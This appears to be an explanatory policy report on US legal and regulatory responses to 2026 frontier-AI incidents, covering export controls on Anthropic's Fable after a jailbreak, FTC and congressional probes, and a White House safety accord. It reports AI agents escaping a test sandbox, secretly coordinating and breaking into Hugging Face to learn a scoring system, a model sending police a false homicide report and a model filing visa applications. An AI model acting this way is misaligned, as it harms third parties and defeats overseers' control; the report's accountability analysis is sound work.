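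Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that models already on the market could find them. After two weeks of further tests, it reported that weaker models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had identified the same flaws. It also reported that every model it tried could produce the exploit code, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, cutting off Fable did not stop a foreign army from getting the help described in Amazon's report, because a Chinese model could provide it.

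These tests show what other models could do with the examples in the report. Officials also had to consider how much more an attacker might have extracted from Fable with a few weeks' work, which the tests didn't measure. Anthropic said the jailbreak unlocked none of the abilities that set Mythos apart, but it had an interest in that conclusion because its product was off the market. The government has published no competing analysis.

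CAISI researchers tested Fable's safeguards before and after the repair and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". This indirect evidence weakens the case for an emergency, although a model with dangerous abilities may need even stronger protection. The repair was a new classifier that blocked Amazon's jailbreak in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocked a larger number of harmless requests during routine programming.

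Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the decision before a House committee in July. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said (S&P Global, 2026). He said it was based on the department's own evaluation of the risks, and that CAISI makes such assessments for the department. Government testers had worked on Fable before its release, so officials had earlier work to draw on when they acted on 11 June. But if they already had evidence of an unacceptable danger before the launch two days earlier, they let the launch go ahead anyway.

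The public evidence supports Anthropic's view of this jailbreak more than the officials' view, but officials have a stronger point about who should decide. A developer losing money every day has reason to call a flaw minor, and there was no agreed scale for checking its judgement. After the dispute, Anthropic began drafting such a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack still requires and how easily others could find the method. Amazon's discovery would presumably score low on the first measure, since Anthropic's tests suggest that other models offered the same help.

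### The law behind the letter

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute on exports of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. BIS applies it through the Export Administration Regulations. Normally BIS lists an item publicly, with the reasons for controlling it, and exporters check whether they need a licence to send it to a given country. A new entry takes time to write and reveals the government's concerns to everyone, including rivals abroad.

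BIS can move faster by sending an "is informed" letter, in which it tells one company that it now needs a licence to export something it could previously export without one. The requirement applies immediately, without public notice or comment. In August 2022 BIS used such letters to stop Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China without a licence, and published general rules two months later. BIS published no rule after the letter to Anthropic.

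Kessler said the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. An ordinary licence application also goes to the Defense, State and Energy Departments, so Commerce can involve fewer officials when it imposes a restriction by letter than when it decides whether to release an applicant from it.

The letter reached the public through Bloomberg, which published it on 16 June, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Lutnick had cited two provisions:

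- **Section 744.22(b) of the regulations** lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.
- **Section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50**, part of the 2018 Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

Each provision has a gap. The first applies only to a short list of countries, but Lutnick's order covered every foreigner. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called that scope unprecedented but accepted that the models' reported abilities gave the department some factual basis for concern. The best argument for such a broad order is the risk of diversion, since a Russian agent can open an account from Canada and Anthropic may not notice. That argument is much weaker for a Canadian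 engineer who works at Anthropic and whose identity the company has checked.

The second provision has no such list of countries and expressly allows interim controls by letter. But it covers technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process with public notice and comment. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four House members asked whether the department had followed that process. Kessler replied in July about letters in general and did not explain how this technology qualified.

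In January 2020, BIS controlled AI software more conventionally, by publishing a rule on programs that automate the analysis of satellite and aerial images. It used a temporary category for items not yet on the main list. The rule was strict about foreign staff, who needed a licence even for software they had written themselves, according to Law360's *A Look at New Limits on Geospatial Imagery Software*. But any developer could read the rule and see whether it applied. Mayer Brown suggested using the same category for AI models once officials had decided which abilities concerned them.

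### Is answering a prompt an export?

Even a valid licence requirement covers only exports. Sending a copy of Fable's weights from Anthropic to a computer in Toronto would be an export in the ordinary sense. But a user in Toronto who asks Fable a question receives only the answer, and the model stays on Anthropic's servers.

The law is similar for foreigners inside the United States. Under the rule on deemed exports, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national counts as exporting it to that person's country. If an American company shows secret turbine designs to a French engineer in Ohio, that counts as exporting them to France. The rule may well cover foreign employees of Anthropic who work directly with the weights. To apply it to someone who only types questions into a chat window, the department has to show that answering those questions releases the model.

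BIS's earlier guidance supports the opposite view. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. A 2016 rule added that potential access to technology is not a release if the technology itself remains hidden. Companies around the world built cloud services on that understanding.

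The House of Representatives apparently also doubted that existing export law covers every foreign login. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control foreigners' remote use of listed technology. The House would have had little need for the bill if BIS could already control all such use. But the bill is only weak evidence of existing law, because Congress sometimes legislates to confirm a power that an agency already claims.

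*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) sets out the government's case that export controls have always covered intangible technology as well as machines, and that a frontier model is the sort of dual-use capability they exist to govern. On this argument, a foreign arms maker can use an e-mailed blueprint as easily as a paper one, so it would be odd if a company could avoid the law by keeping the blueprint on a server and answering questions about it.

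The department could make that argument more precise by treating the answers as the export. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use an item. If Fable explained to a foreigner how to build a controlled piece of hacking software, the explanation might qualify as technology. This theory avoids the problem of release because the user plainly receives the answer. It would support a ban on certain answers, but the letter covered the whole model, including its help with harmless tasks such as writing poems and preparing tax returns. Rozenshtein thought the department would have to justify the wider ban as a precaution, by arguing that Anthropic's filters could not reliably separate dangerous answers from harmless ones. Lutnick did not specify in his letter which controlled items the answers might help someone build.

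The department could also point to distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this, so it could hardly deny that answers can transfer some of a model's abilities. The Harvard essay compared distillation with reverse-engineering object code, the machine-readable form of a program. A skilled engineer can recover some of the program's design from it, but the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. By analogy, the possibility of copying a model's abilities would not make every conversation a release.

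On balance, the regulations and BIS's past practice better support the reading that ordinary use is not an export. The department has its strongest case on the weights and on particular dangerous answers, but these were a tiny part of what it stopped.

### Published information and the control on weights

The Harvard essay identified another possible defense for Anthropic. Export rules do not cover published technology and software, meaning material available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. But Anthropic had not published Fable in this sense, because it sold access to the model's answers and kept the weights secret. Mythos was not open to the public at all. The exemption would be much more useful to a developer that posts its weights online for anyone to download. It is also in tension with Anthropic's better argument, that its customers never receive the model, although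 lawyers may argue both.

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which restricted exports of advanced chips and, for the first time, of model weights. The weight controls applied to unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in the 2023 reporting order. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS under Trump announced that it was rescinding the rule. Mayer Brown describes the result as a policy of not enforcing it.

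That decision left BIS without a control specific to frontier models when Fable appeared a year later. The abandoned rule would have been a poor substitute for Lutnick's letter because it would have regulated where Anthropic could store or send copies of its weights without stopping foreigners from querying the model.

### Would a free-speech challenge succeed?

Requiring a licence to communicate with foreigners resembles the licensing system in Daniel Bernstein's encryption case, which the government lost for a time. Justice Department lawyers had warned about such rules in 1978, and Justice Department (1981) repeated the warning. It advised that arms-export officials could not normally require a licence merely because a speaker had reason to believe that foreigners might take technical data abroad and use it to make weapons. A related opinion, republished by the Knight First Amendment Institute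 as *Constitutionality of Proposed Revisions of the Export Administration Regulations*, found that courts were quite likely to strike down planned Commerce rules on sharing technical data with foreign nationals as too broad.

Those opinions concerned people sharing what they knew. Courts have not settled whether a model's answers are speech or, if they are, whose speech they are. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal trial judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. Anthropic could instead rely on its choices in training the model, or its customers could rely on their right to receive information, but neither argument has a clear precedent in a case like this.

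The government would reply that it was controlling a hacking tool, whatever ideas the tool also expressed. It could cite *TikTok v. Garland*. In that January 2025 case, the Supreme Court upheld a law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the United States, and gave considerable weight to official judgements about national security. But Congress had debated and passed that law, whereas Lutnick wrote to one company without giving reasons.

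If a court accepted that the models' answers were speech, the breadth of the June order would count heavily against it, because the order stopped Fable from explaining French grammar as well as from writing exploits. An order limited to exploit code would be much easier to defend, so Lutnick could have lost in court and then obtained most of what he needed with a narrower letter.

A developer may have a better argument based on fair procedure. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the federal appeals court in Washington held that a company ordered to sell its wind farms for national security reasons had a right to see the unclassified evidence and answer it. Anthropic received verbal evidence and a letter with no details. The government would argue that an emergency justified acting first, and that no one has a constitutional right to export. Neither argument is a reason the government could not have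 shown Anthropic the evidence in writing the following week.

### The difficulty of getting to court

A company usually challenges a federal agency under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges set aside decisions that are unreasonable, poorly explained or contrary to law. Congress exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the Administrative Procedure Act. A developer can still bring constitutional claims. It can also argue that officials acted entirely outside their powers, but judges rarely agree. FedEx made this argument against the Commerce Department in a dispute over FedEx's liability for customers' illegal shipments, and the appeals court in Washington rejected it in 2022. The court required an obvious violation of a clear statutory command, not just a mistaken reading of the law.

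Under this standard, a judge hearing the dispute over remote access could think BIS was probably wrong to treat a conversation as an export and still refuse to intervene, because the statute did not plainly forbid that reading.

Anthropic did not sue over the June letter. It was already fighting the Pentagon in two courts, and a few weeks earlier it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, with a valuation above $900 billion. It had more to gain from a quick settlement than from a precedent. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable. On 23 June, Legion asked a federal court in Washington to set the directive aside. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports Legion's claim that the department had exceeded its authority under the 2018 Act.

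Legion also argued that Fable and its answers were "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from the Treasury's economic sanctions, a separate set of trade controls. The emerging-technology section that Lutnick cited borrows the same exemption, which makes the argument more relevant to this case. But the department lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, which removed the main reason for an injunction, and no ruling on the legal questions is publicly known.

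### What the government got in return

The talks gave officials much more than licence applications. In withdrawing the controls, Lutnick cited three commitments: to look for and deal with security risks, to work with officials on standards for current and future releases, and to tell the government about malicious activity. Anthropic's own announcement was more detailed. It promised to

- give selected officials expanded early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards,
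- assign its own technical staff to help government testers,
- notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and let them test the new safeguards,
- share its reports on attackers before publishing them, and
- provide computing power and dedicated teams for joint research.

An ordinary demand for records would not have produced computing power, engineers or promises about future models. But not all of these commitments resulted from the letter, because Anthropic had already given officials early access to models for nearly two years, and some of the commitments continued that work.

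Under its older agreement with CAISI, Anthropic faced no formal penalty if it disappointed the testers. But in his final letter, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company failed "to adhere to its commitments", as quoted in Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The law firm noted that the exact terms of the commitments remained undisclosed and that the letter gave Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Lutnick addressed the letter to Tom Brown, the company's chief compute officer, and not to Amodei.

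He also said publicly that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Trump's order four weeks earlier had disclaimed any requirement for such approval.

At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next company come forward under a voluntary framework. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the framework. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in the contract dispute, later threatened to use export controls too.

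## FTC and congressional inquiries after the 2026 agent break-ins

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for storing and sharing models and code. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* summarises a later assessment by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. More than 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's scoring system worked. OpenAI's models also got into accounts on four other services.

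More incidents came to light that autumn. OpenAI said its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had sent Philadelphia police a false report of a homicide.

The public knew only what the companies and the outside researchers they invited chose to publish. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and mainly examined one week in July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May. The FTC and Congress can both compel the companies to disclose more, and both opened inquiries.

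### Two kinds of FTC demand

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the Commission order companies to file written reports under oath, even if it does not suspect anyone of breaking the law. The Commission usually uses this power to study an industry, and it often sends the same questions to several companies. The commissioners vote on the orders.

A civil investigative demand is part of a law-enforcement investigation. It can require documents, written answers, physical objects and testimony. It must describe the conduct under investigation and the applicable law. Once the commissioners have voted for a resolution authorising compulsory demands on a subject, any one of them can sign a demand. They adopted such a resolution for AI products in November 2023, with a term of ten years. Reporters usually call these demands subpoenas, which work in much the same way.

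The Commission should have five members, no more than three of them from one party. Trump dismissed the two Democrats in 2025, and only two Republicans now remain, according to Boursorama's *La FTC s'intéresse à l'IA de Google dans les établissements scolaires*. Their two votes are enough to issue 6(b) orders. National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study* reported that on 28 October 2026 Chairman Andrew Ferguson and Commissioner Mark Meador voted 2–0 to send such orders to nine companies about how they use personal data to set prices and pay. The companies had 45 days to answer.

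A company that objects to a civil investigative demand has to move quickly:

1. Within 14 days it meets FTC staff to discuss narrowing the demand.
2. Within 20 days, or by the due date if that is earlier, it can petition the Commission to limit or quash the demand. The petition normally becomes public.
3. If the Commission rejects the petition and the company still refuses, the FTC asks a federal trial judge to order compliance. The judge applies the *Morton Salt* test.
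4. If the company disobeys the judge, it is in contempt of court.

The procedure for a 6(b) order is similar, but a company in default also owes a daily penalty, starting 30 days after the FTC notifies it. The penalty is roughly $700 a day, which is negligible for a frontier developer.

Courts seldom let a company sue over an FTC demand before the FTC itself sues. But in August 2025 a trial judge in Washington temporarily blocked a demand to Media Matters, a group that monitors conservative media, finding that the demand was probably retaliation for the group's reporting on Elon Musk's platform X. Anthropic could try the same argument, since another judge has found that the Pentagon punished it for criticising the government. It would need evidence that the FTC had the same motive, and the FTC could reply that it sent OpenAI a similar demand on the same day.

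The FTC is also most likely to obtain model weights through a civil investigative demand. Its rules let it use one to demand data in any electronic form, whereas it uses 6(b) orders to obtain reports. But the FTC would still have to explain how a file of numbers could help it decide whether a company had misled or harmed consumers.

### Earlier questions to AI companies

In January 2024 the FTC sent 6(b) orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI about the first three companies' investments in the last two. It asked how the deals affected decisions on new products and who had rights to oversee the AI developers. The companies also had to hand over what they had told other government bodies, including foreign ones, in inquiries on the same topics. FTC staff published a report a year later.

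The FTC's orders of September 2025 came closer to safety testing. The commission voted unanimously to send them to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, seeking information about chatbots that act as companions (Mintz, 2025). The FTC asked how the companies measured, tested and monitored their chatbots and what they did to limit use by children, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta, OpenAI Face FTC Inquiry on Chatbot Impact on Kids* (2025). It also asked how they made money from the chatbots and shared users' data (Swift and Miller, 2025, *Google, Meta, OpenAI, others hit by US FTC investigative demand over chatbots*).

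The FTC could send developers a 6(b) order about agents that leave their test environments without accusing anyone of wrongdoing, but in 2026 it chose an investigation instead. A full answer to such an order would describe a company's tests, the harms it found and its response. BIS sought similar information under the 2023 reporting order, though about weapons and cyberattacks.

### The 2026 investigation

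On 30 September 2026, a senior FTC official confirmed the agency's investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and METR after the New York Post reported it. Capelouto and Gold (2026) wrote in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the investigation had begun earlier in the year. The FTC issued civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. According to Infobae, OpenAI said it would cooperate constructively.

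On 26 October the Commission also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). A spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but didn't name the companies. By 4 November the FTC had given no date for the testimony and had not announced a case. It may take a long time to announce one. In July 2023 the agency sent OpenAI a 20-page demand about data security and false statements ChatGPT made about people, and that inquiry is not known to have led to a case.

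The inclusion of METR matters to other outside evaluators. The FTC can demand records from anyone who has relevant evidence, so it may be able to obtain METR's notes from its six days at OpenAI even if OpenAI resists handing over its own records. That helps investigators, but it also gives developers a reason to show outside evaluators less, at a time when they are promising to give more evaluators access.

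Ferguson also co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, according to Infobae. A developer that reports an incident to the White House is therefore also telling the head of the agency investigating it.

### What the FTC could allege

The FTC's investigation concerns unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). "Unfair" and "deceptive" have separate legal tests.

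A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The October demands covered marketing material as well as incident records, so FTC staff can compare what a company told customers about its safeguards with what its engineers wrote to one another. If OpenAI had advertised its controls as reliable while staff knew that agents were bypassing them, the FTC would have a conventional deception case. But most customers buy a chatbot or a coding tool, and they may not have read or cared about any claim about how OpenAI isolates unreleased models.

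A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and its benefits do not outweigh the injury. This test fits the break-in better, because Hugging Face's users could do nothing to stop it. The injured consumers don't have to be OpenAI's customers. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), the federal appeals court for the western states upheld an unfairness case against a website that fraudsters had used to write cheques on strangers' bank accounts. The FTC would still have to show substantial injury to consumers, and the best-documented victim is a company. OpenAI would also argue that testing models for dangerous abilities benefits everyone.

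Ferguson has been cautious about blaming AI companies for what their tools might do. In 2024 he dissented when the Commission acted against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake product reviews, and under his leadership the Commission cancelled the order in December 2025. But Rytr's customers would have posted the reviews, whereas OpenAI was running these agents itself. In September Ferguson told Reuters that companies must answer for harm done by their chatbots. According to Infobae, he added that the logs showed systems following instructions, not acting on their own. That is hard to reconcile with METR's account of agents building an unauthorised message board, but Ferguson's version would simplify the FTC's case because it leaves the developer responsible for everything.

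ABC News notes that FTC investigations can lead to civil penalties. The agency can normally fine a first offender only for breaking a specific rule, because the general ban on unfair and deceptive acts carries no fine by itself. Most cases end in a settlement, often one that lasts 20 years and requires regular outside audits. A settlement could therefore require OpenAI to report regularly on its safeguards before Congress requires this of all frontier AI developers.

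### Senator Hawley's 16 questions

Members of Congress started with letters, which a company can ignore. On 31 July, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked OpenAI for a briefing. In August, a group of House Democrats led by Greg Casar asked for the agents' logs. According to a follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar, OpenAI referred them to its conference talk, its blog post, its technical reports and the METR assessment, all of which were already public.

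Republican senator Josh Hawley's letter carried the most weight because he chaired the Senate homeland security subcommittee on disaster management. In the six-page letter, dated 9 September, he asked Sam Altman 16 questions, requested a wide range of documents about the incident and OpenAI's internal policies, and set a deadline of 1 October. Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that he called the company's handling of the test "reckless".

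Hawley's main accusation was that OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving and let the tests continue. The METR assessment could not settle this, because it did not determine when OpenAI found out. Hawley also pointed out that the outside researchers could not query the unreleased model behind 95 per cent of the attack activity. Internal messages would probably show whether OpenAI knew, so the request for documents mattered more than the 16 questions.

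Democrats also sent demands. Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Altman the same day about reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing, and set a deadline of 24 September. Chris Van Hollen asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information about the models' risks. An OpenAI spokesperson said in response to the senators' inquiries that the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026).

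Hawley held a hearing on 30 September, the day before his deadline. METR's president, Chris Painter, asked for more public reporting of incidents and of how well safeguards work. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reported that several senators agreed with Painter but that the hearing ended without a decision on next steps. Neither a written answer from OpenAI to the 16 questions nor a subpoena from Hawley is publicly known.

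### From a letter to contempt

If a company ignores a letter, the committee can issue a subpoena. Each committee's rules determine whether the chair can do this alone or needs a vote or the minority party's agreement. The company usually negotiates over dates and search terms. It can't normally ask a judge to quash the subpoena, because the Constitution protects members of Congress from lawsuits over their legislative work. To get a ruling, it has to refuse to comply and wait for Congress to try to enforce the subpoena.

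If a company or its executive refuses to comply, the committee and then the full House or Senate can vote to hold either in contempt. The chamber may refer the case to the Justice Department, which decides whether to prosecute. A conviction can bring up to a year in prison. The chamber can instead ask a judge to order compliance, as the Senate did with Backpage, a website that carried sex advertisements. A subcommittee subpoenaed its chief executive in October 2015, and the Senate voted 96–0 to sue in March 2016. A judge ordered him to produce the documents that August, ten months after the subpoena.

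A subpoena must also serve a legislative purpose. Three Supreme Court decisions set out what that means:

- ***McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927).** The Senate was investigating a former attorney general and had his brother, a banker, arrested for refusing to testify. The Court held that Congress needs information to legislate well, and it presumed that the Senate had a proper purpose although no bill was pending.
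- ***Watkins v. United States* (1957).** A union organiser told the House Un-American Activities Committee about himself but would not name people who had left the Communist Party. The Court overturned his conviction because the committee had not made clear what it was investigating or how the questions related to it. Congress, it said, has no power "to expose for the sake of exposure".
- ***Trump v. Mazars* (2020).** House committees wanted Trump's financial records from his accountants and banks. The Court required closer scrutiny when a subpoena seeks a president's personal papers, including evidence of the legislative purpose and a request no broader than that purpose needs. It repeated that Congress may not use subpoenas to enforce the law.

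OpenAI would have trouble using any of these limits against a subpoena about Hugging Face. Several bills on AI incidents are pending, which is more than the Senate had in *McGrain*, and the special test in *Mazars* protects presidents, not companies. *Watkins* could help with individual questions. For example, an executive could object if a committee investigating July's break-in asked about his political donations without explaining the connection. A committee that announced it wanted to prove a crime would also be open to challenge, but careful staff would keep such a claim out of the opening statement.

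### The new Congress

Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 in November, and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to Lau and colleagues. The Democrats will take over the committees on 3 January 2027, and members who could only write letters in August will be able to subpoena the logs.

WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies, expects committees to ask how developers test models before release and monitor them afterwards. It also expects questions about CAISSI's independence and the Pentagon's dealings with developers. In answering, officials may make public some of what they learned through voluntary testing.

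The committees will divide their attention between AI laboratories and other subjects. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks lawmakers' plans, and many of its recent entries concern Nvidia's chief executive and chip sales to China. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a select panel on AI because it would take over part of their work.

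Congress could also require every developer to report incidents. Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. Politico, as summarised by Lau and colleagues, reports that the new version would expand incident reporting, add disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, and override only weaker state laws. If the final text defines incidents to include accidents in a company's own tests, it would cover a break-in like July's, which the AI Kill Switch Act might not cover.

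Trump can veto any of these bills. Even if every Democrat voted to override him, they would need 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. Some Republicans would probably join them, and Hawley wants to go further than many Democrats by making developers liable for harm their agents cause. But Republican leaders have backed voluntary commitments, so a compulsory reporting law in 2027 looks possible rather than likely.

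### What Anthropic had to tell investors

Anthropic disclosed some information under securities law, without any investigation. A company that wants to sell shares to the public must register the sale with the SEC and describe its material risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. If the prospectus contains a material error or omission, buyers can sue the company without proving that it meant to mislead them.

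Anthropic (2026) submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus on 1 June and published the prospectus on 26 October, the day the FTC demanded its executives' testimony. Risks fill 93 of the 335 pages. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes warnings that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that models could "resist shutdown". The company also says that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, it cannot guarantee that it will recognise every ability it ought to restrict, and its checks on customers vary with how they access its models.

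Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), which describes an early October version of the document, reports that Anthropic used the section on government to list the president's February order, the supply-chain-risk designation and the June export controls, and to warn that similar actions could follow. Anthropic also told investors that the FTC investigation might be costly and force it to change the design of its models.

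The list of risks in Anthropic's prospectus would not tell an official how well Claude can plan a cyberattack. The list protects the company from lawsuits, so lawyers have much more reason to make it long than to make it precise. Even so, Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company was playing down the danger and trying to sound as normal as possible. FTC staff can still use the signed prospectus as a point of comparison if Anthropic's advertising makes stronger claims about its safeguards.

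SEC rules adopted in 2023 also require listed companies to report a material cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The definition covers harm to the company's own systems and data, so it would not include an incident in which an agent damaged only someone else's systems. The company might still have to disclose the resulting lawsuits or lost revenue in its regular reports.

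### Speed, secrecy and force

| Route | Speed | Who sees the answers | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC 6(b) order | 45 days to answer; about a year to a published study | FTC staff; the public gets findings without trade secrets | Daily penalty and a court order |
| FTC civil investigative demand | Weeks, or months if the company fights | FTC staff, unless a case follows | Court order, then contempt |
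| Congressional subpoena | Weeks by agreement; ten months for Backpage | The committee, which can publish what it likes | Contempt vote, then prosecution or a court order |
| Securities disclosure | When the company wants to sell shares, then at regular intervals | Everyone | It can't sell shares to the public |

A civil investigative demand is the strongest of these options for obtaining the detailed logs of the July attack. It can compel documents and testimony, judges usually enforce it, and a developer can hand over security details without revealing them to attackers. But the public may learn nothing for years, and two commissioners from the president's party decide whether to pursue the case. A congressional committee is better placed to inform the public, but its criminal referrals go to Trump's Justice Department, so a company he favours has less to fear from them than one he dislikes.

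The Act that keeps companies' files confidential does not allow the FTC to withhold them from Congress. If a committee chair asks for the records that OpenAI and Anthropic produced in the autumn, the FTC must notify the companies, but their objections cannot stop it from sending the files.

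## The White House accord and incident reporting

Subpoenas and congressional letters deal with incidents that someone has already revealed. In autumn 2026 the White House tried to prevent such incidents, or at least to hear about them sooner. It agreed to a voluntary accord with six companies, then publicly told the whole industry to report incidents. Congress had passed no new law to support either step.

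### The text of the accord

President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord on 29 September 2026. Its formal title is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign, although Microsoft lets CAISI test its models.

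The document is one page long. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of it. Each company promised to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
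2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet to set standards and best practices. They accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law as the technology develops.

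All the reports go to the company's own board. In the published text, the companies do not promise to tell the government about incidents, or to share the auditor's findings with officials or the public. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not set up a common auditor or a single testing method either. One company could hire specialists to attack its controls for three months while another paid a consultant to read its policies for a week, and both could claim to have kept the promise.

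The accord has no legal force. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump has called it "morally binding", but it includes no penalty and gives no agency power to enforce it. Sixteen companies made earlier voluntary safety commitments to the Biden White House in 2023 and 2024. Jennifer Wang, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues later scored them on public evidence and found an average of 53 per cent overall and 17 per cent for protecting model weights. A company that protected its weights well but didn't disclose it would have scored badly, so the low figure may partly reflect secrecy. Because the companies had no duty to disclose, outsiders could not tell secrecy from poor protection.

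### The dates agreed in December

On 3 December officials met the signatories to set deadlines. CNA (2026) quotes the White House's account of what the companies agreed:

- By 31 December 2026 they will form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for introducing the controls.
- By 31 January 2027 they will have minimum internal standards for those controls. Each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by the same date to review whether it is keeping to the accord.

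The auditors will therefore start up to a month before the companies have to settle the standards for the audits. This may be harmless, since an experienced auditor can help write good standards. But the standards are internal, so a company could pass its audit by setting weak ones. The board's deadline is also less binding than the others, because the companies only aim to meet it and would not break a commitment by missing it.

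### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Clayton leads it with FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources agency. It held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026).

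The charter gives the task force 120 days, which would end on 12 February 2027 if counted from that meeting. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* describes how the members divided the work. Michael leads a committee on reporting and response, Kupor one on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson one on law enforcement and responsibility. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on carrying out the accord. The president's council of science advisers will report on AI risks in three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability".

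The members did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would act against any wrongdoing. The task force can coordinate these agencies, but it has no known power to fine a company or demand its records.

The Justice Department already had its own AI task force, created in January 2026 under an executive order from the previous month to challenge state AI laws in court. Some of those laws require incident reports. California gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report the most serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a limit of 72 hours. These state laws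 might require some of the same reports that another federal task force was telling companies to make without citing a statute.

### Twenty visa applications

The Super Intelligence Force took its first action before it had a charter. On Thursday 8 October, Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the public form on the department's website, one in May and 19 in August. The department had processed none of them, and an official said nobody had hacked its systems (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

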